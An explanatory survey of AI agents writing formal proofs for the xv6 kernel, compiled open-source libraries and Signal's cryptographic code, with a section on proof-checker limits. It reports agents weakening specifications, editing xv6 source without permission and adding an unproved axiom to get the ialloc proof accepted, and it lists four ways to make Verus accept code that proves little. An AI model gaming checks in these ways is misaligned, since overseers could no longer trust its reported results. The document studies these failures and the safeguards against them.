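Changing the verifier could also make some of the training less useful. In one IronKV task, a function removes an entry from a sorted list that has no duplicates, and the proof must show that the set of remaining entries is correct. The human proof reasons about sets in several steps. VeruSyn's model wrote two assertions about positions in the list, and Z3 proved the rest. A model that has learned to rely on Z3 for such steps would have to learn to prove them itself wherever Lean's automation could not.

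## The xv6 kernel proved with AI agents, 2026

Most of the agents described so far filled in missing proofs for code that people had already specified. IDS went further, but its agents could choose code that was easy to prove. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had agents write almost the entire Rocq correctness proof for xv6, a Unix-like kernel not designed for verification.

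People at MIT wrote the xv6 kernel for teaching in 2006, modeled it on Unix Version 6 and later moved it to RISC-V processors, according to MIT's *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system*. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, somewhat fewer than seL4, but does more in privileged mode, including a file system that survives crashes, a disk driver, pipes and the usual Unix system calls. It runs on several cores at once, and an interrupt can arrive in the middle of most kernel code, whereas seL4's proofs cover one core and a kernel that checks for interrupts only at a few points.

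### A theorem about the console

The main theorem concerns only what someone at the serial console could observe: when the power goes on and off, what the user types, and what the system prints. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages, and nothing else. The theorem allows this session:

```
[power on]
init: starting sh
$ echo hello world
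hello world
$ echo again > f
[power failure and reboot]
init: starting sh
$ cat f | grep a
again
```

It forbids this one:

```
[power on]
init: starting sh
$ echo foo
bar
```

To print the right words, the kernel has to find the `echo` program on disk, load it into memory, run it and send its output to the serial port, without interference from any other process. To print `again` after the reboot, it also has to recover the file. The theorem covers every order in which eight cores and the devices can act, and a power failure at any moment. It therefore rules out a large class of kernel bugs without listing them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had to verify the programs that run, including the shell, `echo`, `cat` and `grep`.

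A user can also run an unverified program in a sandbox, which blocks system calls such as opening files. The program could print a fake shell prompt, so once it runs, the theorem allows any console output until the next reboot. But the kernel stays intact, and the program can change only files it inherited already open. If the user overwrites the shell with `echo xx > /sh`, the guarantee about the console is lost permanently, though the kernel's invariants still hold.

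These guarantees required a proof that no user program can corrupt the kernel. The proof covers every instruction a program might execute and shows that each one either stays within the program's own memory or hands control to the kernel. An early version wrongly assumed that a core running a user program is always awake. RISC-V's `WRS.NTO` instruction lets an ordinary program put the core to sleep.

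The theorem restricts what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that hung at startup would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to show that it produces output, but they have not proved *liveness*, meaning that every process keeps making progress. They have not proved *non-interference* either, so one process might be able to learn another's secrets. The seL4 team did prove confidentiality, which is a property of this kind.

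### Why the proof is about machine code

A kernel configures the hardware that its own execution depends on. For example, it writes the page tables that determine where in memory the processor finds the next instruction. The C language does not define page tables or interrupts, so a proof about C code has to make assumptions about them, as seL4's does.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid this by proving their theorem about the bytes of the compiled kernel, running on a formal model of a RISC-V computer. They model the processor cores with the specification adopted by RISC-V International, the organisation behind the design. It is written in a language called Sail, and a tool translates it into Rocq. The specification divides each instruction into smaller steps, such as looking up an address in the page table, fetching the instruction and executing it. They added models of shared memory, the disk,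 the serial ports, the interrupt controller and power failures. All these parts run at once, so one core can change a page-table entry while another is partway through reading the table.

Working with the binary also removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, which matters because compilers transform code in surprising ways. At one point, xv6 computes a process's position in a table by dividing a distance in memory by 360, the size of an entry. Since 360 is 8 × 45, GCC replaces the division with a shift that divides by 8 and a multiplication by a large constant M, chosen so that 45 × M leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2⁶⁴. For the entry at position 2, the distance is 720, and the shift gives 90. Since 90 × M is 2 × 45 × M, and 64-bit arithmetic keeps only the remainder, the result is 2. The xv6 proof has to show that this method gives the correct position for every entry.

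The disadvantage is that even a small change to the source can move addresses throughout the binary and break many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich consider this approach impractical without agents to repair the proofs.

### Ownership of memory, with a spinlock as the example

Eight cores running at once can order their steps in far too many ways for a proof to check each one. *Separation logic* avoids this by recording which part of a program owns each piece of memory. The statement `count ↦ 5` means that the location `count` holds 5 and that only the part of the program that holds this statement may access the location. Rust has similar rules for a value with a single writer. *Concurrent* separation logic adds rules for passing ownership between parts of a program that run at the same time. MachCSL, the framework for xv6, applies these rules to RISC-V instructions and builds on Iris, an existing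 separation logic in Rocq.

Suppose several cores run this code:

```
acquire(&lk);
count = count + 1;
release(&lk);
```

The lock `lk` is a *spinlock*, a word of memory that is 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core holds it. The proof attaches to the lock an invariant that either the word is 0 and the lock owns `count`, or the word is 1 and the lock doesn't own it.

1. `acquire` runs an atomic instruction that writes 1 to the word and returns the old value. If the old value was 1, another core holds the lock, so `acquire` tries again. If it was 0, the lock owned `count` until that instant. The word is now 1, so the invariant no longer requires the lock to own `count`, and the proof can take ownership.
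2. Adding 1 may take three instructions: a load, an addition and a store. No other core can change `count` between them, because it would have to own `count` first.
3. `release` writes 0 to the word. This puts the invariant back in its first case, so the proof must return ownership of `count` to the lock.

The proof of these lines does not refer to the other cores. If another function changed `count` without taking the lock, that function's proof would fail for lack of ownership. One of the xv6 bugs was found this way. `freeproc` changed the record of a process's parent while holding the wrong lock, so its proof lacked ownership of that record.

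A final *adequacy theorem* connects these separate proofs to the machine model. It shows that if every function and device follows the ownership rules, the invariants hold in every possible execution. Its proof must also show that every invariant holds when the machine starts, which exposes any that contradict each other. For example, two parts of xv6 could write to the serial port, each under its own lock. The agents could prove each part separately, but the adequacy theorem could not be proved with both locks owning the same port. This was a real bug, because the two parts could overflow the port's buffer if they ran at the same time.

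A kernel never finishes, so MachCSL's specifications don't have the usual postconditions. Under the specification of `acquire`, the processor can safely run forever from the start of `acquire` if it can safely run forever from the point where `acquire` returns, with the caller now owning `count`. The caller's proof has to establish that condition. Chaining such specifications together extends the guarantee of safe execution back to the first instruction after power-on.

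Ownership can also show that an error can't occur because the machine would run out of memory first. When xv6 loads a program, the program file specifies how much memory it needs. A malicious file could specify so much that the request reaches an address the kernel has reserved, which would make the kernel stop with an error. But the kernel must first allocate physical memory for every address below that one. In the proof, reaching the reserved address would therefore require owning more memory than the machine has, which is a contradiction.

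### Size, time and cost

The project took 102 days and 7,715 commits from the first idea to the finished theorem. The table shows the size of the Rocq development.

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| General theory of RISC-V, its devices and user programs | 265,349 |
| Specifications and proofs for the xv6 kernel | 724,667 |
| Proofs about the shell and other programs | 263,801 |
| Tests and old drafts | 12,457 |
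| All lines written by agents | 1,266,274 |
| Lines generated by tools, such as the kernel binary in Rocq form | 331,166 |
| Total | 1,597,440 |

The kernel part of the proof has about 109 lines per line of source code, roughly five times the ratio for seL4. Much of the difference probably comes from reasoning about single instructions and concurrent cores. The agents also deliberately wrote longer proofs so that Rocq could check them faster. Rocq has tactics that search for a proof step, which save a human a lot of typing but can be slow, so the agents often spelled out the step instead. Rebuilding and checking everything takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

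Nobody has to read most of these lines, because Rocq checks the proofs. To understand the console theorem, a reader needs 630 definitions, which take up 4,627 lines and describe the memory, the devices and what each command may print. The theorem also depends on the Sail model of the processor, which adds about 21,000 lines in Rocq. The trusted computing base also includes Rocq's proof checker, the tool that translates Sail into Rocq and a Python script that copies the kernel binary into Rocq.

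Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the rent of several cloud machines. Subscriptions have a flat price, so this figure does not show what the work would cost at per-token prices. It also excludes the researchers' own time, which they do not report. If both had worked on all 102 days, the total would be a little over half a person-year, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4's first proof. But they could build on Iris and the Sail model, and few people were better prepared. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and both had worked on FSCQ, the verified file system.

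### Who did what

The agents were sessions of Claude Code, up to eight at a time, each with its own copy of the project. Stronger models such as Claude Fable planned large changes and gave well-defined tasks to sub-agents that ran the cheaper Opus or Sonnet. In total the agents ran for 2,153 hours, including time spent waiting for Rocq. These figures are slightly too low because about 9 percent of the session records are missing.

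The surviving records contain 6,058 prompts typed by the two researchers, with a median length of 13 words. Typically, the researchers told the agent to finish the proof of a named function. The long prompts were mostly design decisions, in which they told the agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. The researchers designed MachCSL's overall approach and were closely involved in designing the layers and specifications that divide the kernel into provable pieces.

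Agents were good at repairing proofs, and at proving a function once it had a clear specification and the invariants around it were settled. The project moved to a new version of the xv6 source 26 times, and each time an agent had to fix the proofs that the new binary had broken. For the 25 updates with surviving records, the median repair took 35 minutes and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, because the new source had an extra check and one of the specifications also had to change. All the repairs together used 1.8 percent of the agents' running time.

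After the Rocq proof was complete, an agent translated the whole development into Lean, with much less supervision than the original had needed. The Lean version is about half as long, and Lean checks it about five times faster, partly because the agent simplified the proofs during the translation. When one of the researchers switched the project to Lean, the other noticed little difference except the speed, because their prompts rarely concerned the syntax of either language.

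The agents were bad at inventing abstractions. Their first file system specifications described every operation by its effect on the bytes of disk blocks, and became so long and fragile that the agents could not complete the proofs. The researchers then made the agents define files, directories and inodes (the file system's records of files) as abstract objects, and the agents completed the proofs. The agents also had trouble deciding which function or lock should own which piece of shared state, so people had to design much of the ownership structure.

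### Failures and remedies

Several large tasks ended in what Kaashoek and Zeldovich call a spiral, in which an agent kept adding lemmas and case distinctions without getting closer to a proof. For example, when they assigned the proof about arbitrary user programs, the agent began writing theorems about all the instructions a program might run and all the contents its memory might have. The researchers would watch for several days, stop the agent, throw away its work and start again with a more precise goal. The kernel's page tables, the proof about user programs and the file system's crash recovery each needed three rounds of this. The researchers blame their own incomplete understanding of these problems, and used the failed attempts to find out what the goal had left unspecified.

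Early in the project, agents also weakened specifications. One file held a function's specification, its proof and the abstractions it relied on, and agents would change the specification to make the proof easier, sometimes until it guaranteed nothing. The researchers therefore split the material for each function into four files:

- the specification
- facts about the function's machine code, which a script generates
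- the proof
- a link to the proofs of the functions it calls

This made clear to an agent which files it was supposed to leave alone. It also let Rocq check the function proofs in parallel.

If an agent still weakens a function's specification, the proofs of functions that call it usually fail because they need the missing guarantee, and the proof of the main theorem then fails too. The researchers therefore did not have to review every specification carefully. This safeguard doesn't cover the assumptions or the wording of the main theorem itself.

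Two attempts to prove `ialloc`, which allocates an inode for a new file, show how an agent can get around a proof it cannot complete. In one, the agent changed the xv6 source code so that the proof would go through. The researchers noticed because the agent had no permission to upload changes to the official copy of xv6. In the other, it added an axiom called `create_fresh_ty`, which made Rocq accept the missing step without proof. An automatic report that lists every axiom behind the main theorem revealed this. The agent had not realised that the proof was failing because a bug in another function, `iput`, made the claim false.

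The most serious lapse was in the theorem about crash safety, which for a while assumed that every reboot starts with a fresh copy of the original disk instead of whatever was on the disk when the power failed. The proof was valid, but the theorem was vacuous because it didn't require the file system to recover anything. An agent had recorded the problem as one bullet point in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it near the end, when they asked an agent to confirm that all the projects were finished and it replied that this one was not. By the end, the project had 165,505 lines of such notes, too many to read in full.

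Design notes were still useful for handing work to a new agent. Over a long session, an agent builds up assumptions about the task that nobody has approved, and these can keep it from finishing. The researchers therefore had agents write a status report at natural stopping points and gave the report to a new agent. They also had the new agent explain the state of the work and what it planned to do, which often exposed a bad assumption. Assumptions already built into the code were harder to remove, and agents needed much more supervision to revise old specifications than to write new ones.

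For the hardest changes, several agents reviewed the design before proof work began. One agent had spent about two days revising its plan for the buffer cache, which keeps copies of disk blocks in memory. A second agent read the failed plans and found several deep problems, and a third found more. Within a few hours, the three exchanged the plan about ten times, along with a Rocq draft containing definitions and specifications but no proofs. The first agent then completed the proofs in about two hours. There was no controlled comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time and fresh sessions rather than the review.

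### Two of the bugs

The project found 13 bugs: ten in the kernel, one in `grep`, one in the Sail model and one in the tool that translates Sail into Lean. The two below show how a proof can reveal errors that are hard to catch by testing.

The old version of `iput` had a bug that appeared only with unlucky timing. On disk, each inode is marked free or in use. In memory, xv6 keeps a copy of each active inode and counts its users. When the last user is finished with a deleted file, `iput` is supposed to free the inode.

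1. Process A deletes a file, and `iput` marks its inode as free on disk. It then releases one lock and is about to take another, so for a moment it holds none. The count for the copy in memory still includes A.
2. Process B creates a file and receives the same inode, since it is marked as free. The copy now has two users.
3. B deletes its file. Because the count is two, B's `iput` assumes that someone else still needs the inode. It lowers the count to one and leaves the inode marked as in use.
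4. A continues and lowers the count to zero, without checking again whether the inode should be freed.

The inode now has no name and no users, but xv6 can't reuse it until a cleanup routine finds it at the next reboot. The fix is to lower the count before marking the inode as free. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were at first unsure whether this would break something else in the file system. They added the fix to the official version of xv6 once the proof succeeded with it.

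The other bug involves the instruction cache, which holds recently used instructions for quick access by a core. RISC-V does not require this cache to be updated when memory changes. If a process exits and xv6 loads a new program into the same page of memory, a core that still has the old instructions in its cache could run those instead. The instruction `fence.i` prevents this by ensuring that the core fetches the new contents, but xv6 didn't use it when switching to a user program. Adding that one instruction fixed the bug.

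Testing in the QEMU emulator, where people normally run xv6, would probably never have revealed the bug. In the researchers' tests, QEMU did not run stale instructions, but a real RISC-V board did. A proof can also miss the bug if its machine model has no instruction cache, because the missing `fence.i` then makes no difference. The first version of the paper, from September 2026, used such a model. The theorem ruled out this kind of error only after the researchers added the cache in the second version.

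### How well the model matches real hardware

To look for other gaps, Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 short test programs. They ran them on QEMU, a VisionFive 2 board and a simulated CVA6 processor, leaving out tests for devices that the last two lack. They then tried to prove that the model could produce each result. They found 35 discrepancies, many of them in features that xv6 doesn't use, but one affected the disk driver. The model had carried out disk requests in the order they arrived, while QEMU sometimes reordered them, so the researchers had to change the model, the driver's invariant and the proofs.

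The original model also differed from QEMU in how it treated shared memory. Suppose x and y are both 0. One core sets x to 1 and then reads y, while another sets y to 1 and then reads x. If these steps happened in a single order, at least one core would read a 1. On many processors both can read 0, because each core briefly holds its latest write in a private buffer before the others can see it. The original model did not allow this, but both reads did return 0 when QEMU ran on an ordinary x86 machine.

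The current model includes such buffers and also lets a core carry out reads out of order, but all cores still see writes in one common order. RISC-V's default rules are looser and allow other cores to see one core's writes out of order. The theorem does not apply to chips that do this. The Sail model is also too specific in places. For example, it fixes the size and layout of the cache that stores page-table lookups, which vary between real processors. Tests can reveal such mismatches, as they did here, but they can't show that none are left.

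Two of the 13 bugs were in the trusted description of the hardware. In the Sail model, a core could restore a page-table entry that another core had just deleted, which would give a program access to memory it no longer owned. The researchers found this when they could not prove their page-table invariant, and the model's developers agreed it was an error. An agent found the other bug during the port to Lean. In Sail, a condition of the form "A and B" skips B if A is false, but the Lean translation ran B anyway, including any changes B makes to the machine's state. The proofs would therefore have been about a slightly different processor.

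## Proofs of compiled libraries and of Signal's cryptographic code, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 two projects announced proofs about compiled machine code. The xv6 proof was also about machine code, but these proofs cover software already in wide use. In October Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved that 239 test programs, built from 123 open-source libraries, do not crash on inputs below 64 megabytes. In November Google DeepMind reported that its agents had proved security guarantees for the code that encrypts Signal messages. The Signal proofs cover far less software but establish a much stronger property.

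### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Because a library can't run by itself, its developers write a *fuzz harness*, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such harnesses continuously for many open-source projects. An invented harness for a compression library might look like this:

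```
static uint8_t packed[2 * MAX], unpacked[MAX];

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *in, size_t n) {
    if (n > MAX) return 0;
    size_t m = compress(packed, in, n);
    size_t k = decompress(unpacked, packed, m);
    assert(k == n && memcmp(unpacked, in, n) == 0);
    return 0;
}
```

The assertion fails if decompression doesn't restore the original bytes. A fuzzer can only sample the possible inputs. At a million runs per second, it would need more than 500,000 years to try every eight-byte input.

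Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), whose authors include Nickolai Zeldovich of the xv6 project, describes turning such tests into proofs. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain the steps:

1. The team compiles the library and its harness into one RISC-V program. The compiler adds checks called *sanitizers*, which stop the program at an invalid memory access or other undefined behaviour that might otherwise corrupt data silently.
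2. A tool combines this binary with Theorem's formal models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates the statement to be proved. Nobody writes a separate specification.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new statement for the patched binary, and the agent proves that instead.

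The theorem is that the program finishes normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input below 64 MB, every response the modelled Linux can give and every way it can lay out memory. For the harness above, proving this would therefore establish that decompression always restores the original. The 64 MB limit is a setting, but raising it requires proving the new statement.

A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the proofs total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The trusted computing base consists of the harness, the theorem statement, the models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq, and the software and hardware Rocq runs on.

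An agent that is allowed to change the library could cheat by making the program exit immediately, so that it never crashes. To discourage this, the team penalised patches, gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. Where the agent patched a library, the theorem applies to the patched version, and users don't benefit until the maintainers adopt the fix.

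### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

The project found hundreds of bugs, although developers had already been fuzzing these libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* lists several:

- In a decompression routine, a counter could drop below zero. An unsigned counter then wraps around to a huge number, and in this case the program could write past the end of its memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of almost 64 MB, on a machine with more than 2 GB of memory.
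- One program could read outside the permitted range after a particular sequence of operations on file descriptors, the numbers by which a process refers to its open files.
- libexpat, a popular parser for XML files, had a vulnerability.
- A logic error let a user get around a restriction on loading files.

The image decoder's bug shows the advantage of a proof most clearly, because a proof has to cover inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try. The logic error is a more surprising find, because bypassing a restriction does not necessarily cause a crash. Either a harness contained an assertion that the error violated, or Claude noticed the error while reading the code.

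### One sequence of calls

A harness usually calls a few of the library's functions in a fixed order, and the theorem covers only those calls. Lim and colleagues use a small example to show how a library can still have a bug after such a proof.

The example library has functions to open a stream, read up to a given number of bytes from it and close it. The read function should limit each request to the number of bytes remaining, but it uses the stream's total size as the limit. The harness opens a stream, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes the stream. On the first read, the whole stream remains, so the limit is correct and the proof succeeds for every input. If another program makes two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte stream, the second request is still below 64, so the function allows it and copies bytes 41 to 80, reading 16 bytes past the end.

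For 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public, Lim and colleagues measured what share of the functions the library offers to other programs appear in its harness. They also had agents write *verification harnesses*, which treat the input bytes as instructions for calling the library's functions in any permitted order. The table shows six of the better-known libraries.

| Library | Purpose | Lines of code | Functions in fuzz harness | Functions in verification harness |
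|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | Compression | 17,445 | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 | Compression | 5,871 | 33.3% | 100% |
| zstd | Compression | 50,891 | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap | Capturing network traffic | 46,453 | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON | Reading and writing JSON data | 4,002 | 6.5% | 100% |
| Varnish | Web cache | 120,139 | 0.7% | 71.7% |
| Average of all 29 | | | 22.1% | 89.3% |

The low percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat, because one call to a parser can run much of a library, and a parser that reads untrusted files is often the part an attacker can reach. But the gap does leave real bugs undetected. Lim and colleagues found new ones when they fuzzed the libraries with their own harnesses.

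Nobody has yet published proofs for the verification harnesses, which the team released as challenges. They will be harder to prove because the agent has to find an invariant that every permitted call preserves, rather than follow one fixed sequence of calls from a fresh start. In the stream example, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the stream, and the faulty function breaks it.

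The models of the processor and operating system are also limited to single-threaded programs that contain all their library code in one file, so the proofs don't address errors caused by threads interfering with each other. The binaries are for RISC-V, whereas most phones and servers run Arm or x86 versions of these libraries. The proofs are still good evidence about those versions, because a bug in the C code would usually affect them too, but a different compiler or processor can introduce its own errors.

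### Which part of Signal DeepMind verified

DeepMind verified part of libsignal, the library that implements Signal's encryption protocol, as compiled for Linux on 64-bit Arm processors. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proofs cover PQXDH, which sets up a shared secret between two people even if the recipient is offline, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation.

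In a simplified ratchet, the phones encrypt the first message with key k₁, use a one-way function to compute k₂ from k₁ and k₃ from k₂, and delete each key after use. If an attacker copies k₃, the earlier messages remain safe, because nobody can feasibly compute k₂ from k₃. But the attacker can compute k₄. The phones therefore regularly exchange new key material and mix the resulting secret into the chain of keys, so an attacker who no longer has access to either phone can't compute the keys that come after. The Triple Ratchet combines conventional and post-quantum cryptography in these exchanges to protect against future quantum computers.

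The proofs establish confidentiality and authentication, and show that messages sent before and after certain temporary compromises are protected. These guarantees don't hold if the attacker still has access to the phone. The proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic operations do what their contracts state. Slides published by Lean (2026) describe work by others to verify code at that level in SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library, as engineers rewrite it in Rust.

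The proof doesn't cover the Signal app. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* points out that the proof would probably not expose code added to an app to copy the user's messages. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol, but the proof doesn't cover everything their apps do.

### Specification writers, provers and auditors

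DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Code, divides the work among people and several kinds of agent. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describes three roles:

- *Specification writers.* Researchers and a mix of models translated Signal's security goals into Lean. Human experts reviewed every specification.
- *Provers.* Agents running Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.
- *Auditors.* Other agents looked through the result for places that needed human judgement. They flagged 1 percent of the codebase.

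The agents first wrote Lean definitions of the Arm instructions, registers, memory and system calls, and of how a Linux process runs. The proof about Signal has two parts. According to Tom's Hardware, about 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million connect the binary's instructions to the specifications. Both parts are necessary because a secure design doesn't help if the program departs from it. For example, the design might require a phone to delete k₁ after use, while the program keeps a copy in memory.

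Lean can't check whether the specifications describe what users need, so DeepMind also had people and auditing agents review them. If the 1 percent refers to the Lean code, people had to look at about 65,000 lines. According to Libnanews, the specifications and machine descriptions that must be trusted total about 26,000 lines, roughly as many as for the xv6 theorem. The auditing agents are models and may miss something, so the human review of every specification is the more important safeguard.

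The researchers report that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications." One of them, Swarat Chaudhuri, told Wired that the team does not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs without human control, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026).

### Two old bugs put back

The analysis found no new vulnerabilities. That could mean that the code is sound, or that the specifications are too weak to rule out the bugs it has. To test this, the researchers reintroduced two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed, using an isolated copy of the code. AlphaProof Code proved that both buggy versions were insecure.

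A proof of insecurity is more informative than a failed proof attempt because it settles the question, whereas an agent can give up on a provable statement, as GPT-6 Luna did on the Verus tasks. It also confirms that the specifications rule out at least these two errors. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both in advance, so the test can't show what share of unknown bugs the specifications would catch.

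### Four weeks and twenty person-years

The verification took four weeks. Tom's Hardware compares this with seL4, which it says "purportedly took twenty years to prove", but that figure is in person-years. The four weeks are calendar time for a team of people and many agents, and press reports don't state how many people took part, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a meaningful speed-up.

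DeepMind also benefited from earlier work. In April 2026 the Beneficial AI Foundation, Signal and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, launched Signal Shot, a public project to verify the Signal protocol and eventually the whole app in Lean. Before that, the verification company Cryspen had proved properties of Signal's new post-quantum code. These proofs run automatically whenever the code changes and can reveal, for instance, that a change might make the program stop with an error. According to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, the proofs cover only the core of that code.

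Still, DeepMind's proof goes much further than these earlier ones, and four weeks is remarkably fast for a proof that extends from security goals down to machine instructions. Google declined to disclose what the proof cost, according to Infobae.

### Crashes and secrets

The crash theorem is much weaker than Signal's security guarantees. Suppose the harness at the start of this section called `encrypt` and `decrypt` instead of `compress` and `decompress`. An `encrypt` function that returned the message unchanged would pass, because it wouldn't crash and decryption would always restore the original. Yet anyone on the network could read every message. A ratchet that never changed its key would also pass, because it wouldn't crash and both phones could still decrypt each other's messages.

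Errors like these are called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Ruling them out requires a specification of what the program is supposed to do. The Signal specifications describe what an attacker can do, such as copying a phone's keys at some moment, and which messages must still stay secret.

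DeepMind's proof gives a stronger guarantee but requires stronger assumptions, including that certain cryptographic operations are secure. If someone broke one of those operations, the theorem would remain valid but messages might no longer be secret. A proof that a compression library doesn't crash needs no such assumption. It can also rule out many of the memory errors that attackers use to take control of a program, without anyone having to define what "secure" means for that library.

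Anthropic and Theorem's project covered 123 libraries and DeepMind's covered part of one, largely because of the effort of writing specifications. Anthropic and Theorem could reuse harnesses that developers had already written, while DeepMind needed experts to decide what Signal's code should guarantee. Chaudhuri told Wired that the method is still a long way from scaling to all the world's software. For the crash proofs, the cost of generating them is also an obstacle to wider use. Lim and colleagues suggest reusing proofs for code that several libraries share, so that an agent doesn't have to prove the same functions again for each library.

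## Specifications and assumptions that the proof checker cannot judge

The effort that DeepMind's researchers put into specifications fits a forecast from a year earlier. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make formal verification mainstream:

1. A proof checker rejects every invalid proof.
2. An unreliable model can therefore write proofs, since a mistake costs only another attempt.
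3. Verification becomes much cheaper, so it pays for far more software, including AI-written code that people would otherwise have to review.
4. The challenge is then to specify the right properties, which is still far easier than writing a proof by hand.

The evidence so far supports the point about cost best. The other three need qualifications.

### Can a bad proof pass?

Kleppmann describes the checker as a small, verified program that an invalid proof has virtually no chance of passing. Proof assistants come close to this, but they have bugs. On July 28, 2026, Lean fixed one that let a malicious program make Lean's kernel accept a proof of "false", from which every other statement follows (Lean, 2026). Even the tool that Lean recommends for checking untrusted proofs didn't catch it. According to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana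 Kumar had used the bug three days earlier in an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers.

The Lean project credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to find another such bug in July, and in September the project fixed three more found through adversarial testing with AI. Triggering either July bug required a deliberately malicious program, so a model is unlikely to do it by accident. The greater risk is an agent that will try anything to get its proof accepted. A second, independent checker helps, but Kumar showed that one proof can exploit different bugs in two checkers.

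Verus fits Kleppmann's description less well, because it relies on Z3, a large program, and on its own translation of Rust into formulas. When Z3 reports that no counterexample exists, it gives Verus nothing to inspect. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) therefore had agents extend Z3 to write a *certificate*, a step-by-step justification of its answer, and build verified programs that check certificates. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 of Z3's answers for 20 Rust packages, in about the time Verus needed. The project also found formulas that Z3 answers incorrectly, though Verus does not produce formulas of those kinds. All 20 packages were the project's own, so other Verus code may use features that the certificates don't cover.

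A valid proof also doesn't cover code outside its scope. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reports that a 156-byte file could make a verified ZIP program write past the end of a buffer. The fault was in Lean's runtime system, which the proofs assumed was correct. *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) had earlier found 16 bugs in three verified systems, including Chapar and Verdi. Some of these bugs crashed servers or produced wrong results.

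### Unreliable models and the price of a proof

A model's mistakes are harmless only if the model can change nothing but the proof. When agents in the VeruSAGE and xv6 projects got stuck on a proof, they sometimes added an assumption or an axiom. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) helps agents prove in Rocq that real-time tasks meet their deadlines. It guards against such changes by making its libraries read-only and keeping a copy of the original theorem. An independent audit rejects any proof that changes the theorem, weakens a definition or adds an axiom.

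The claim about cost has held up well. Kleppmann puts seL4's proof at half a person-day per line of code. For xv6, even if both researchers had worked on all 102 days, the figure would be about 0.03 person-days per line, or 15 minutes. Cheaper proofs may still not make verification mainstream. As Kleppmann notes, users bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have less reason to pay for verification, whatever its price.

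### Four ways to pass Verus and prove little

Suppose an operating system keeps a table of processes in which `used[k]` is true if slot k is taken. This invented function should return a free slot:

```
fn find_free(used: &Vec<bool>) -> (r: usize)
    requires
        exists|k: int| 0 <= k < used.len() && !used[k],
    ensures
        r < used.len(),
        !used[r as int],
```

An honest body would search the table. Each of these changes makes Verus accept one that doesn't:

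- The body is `assume(!used[0]); 0`. Verus takes it as true that slot 0 is free, and the function always returns 0.
- The function carries the tag `#[verifier::external_body]`, so its unchecked body can return `used.len()`, a slot that doesn't exist.
- The `requires` clause has the extra line `forall|k: int| 0 <= k < used.len() ==> used[k]`, which means that every slot is taken. This contradicts the existing line that some slot is free. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the body can return 0.
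- The `ensures` clause lacks its last line. Any slot in the table is now an acceptable answer, including 0.

A tool can list the assumption and the trusted function by searching the source for the constructs named in Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components*. The search has to cover the whole project, because an unproved specification can be in a different module from its function, as Verus' *assume_specification* describes. Philipp's project keeps a list of every accepted shortcut and the reason for it, and a script stops the build if the code and the list differ. Deliberate attacks showed that such scripts need as much testing as the proofs they protect. Even with a complete list, someone still has to judge whether each assumption is true.

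A developer can expose many contradictory preconditions in Verus by writing a proof function with the same `requires` clause as the original function and the conclusion `ensures false`. If Verus accepts it, no caller can meet the precondition. A rejection doesn't rule out a contradiction, because Z3 may have missed it, so a small verified test that calls the original function on a concrete table is a better check.

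Callers may still violate a precondition that they could meet, because Verus checks only verified callers. Verus' *Calling verified code from unverified code* describes the option `-V check-safe-api`, which checks whether a package is safe to call from unverified Rust. For functions that fail this check, the document recommends a wrapper that tests the precondition at run time. For `find_free`, the wrapper could return `None` when the table is full.

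Someone has to read a weak `ensures` clause to notice that it is weak, because the specification is consistent and the program satisfies it. HAMR's *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts* warns that an incomplete contract verifies just as a correct one does, and recommends trying contracts on concrete test cases. Philipp found this weakness in the project's own work, where the specification of one certificate checker requires only that whatever the checker accepts is correct. A checker that secretly rejected some valid certificates would also satisfy it.

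### Is the specification the easier part?

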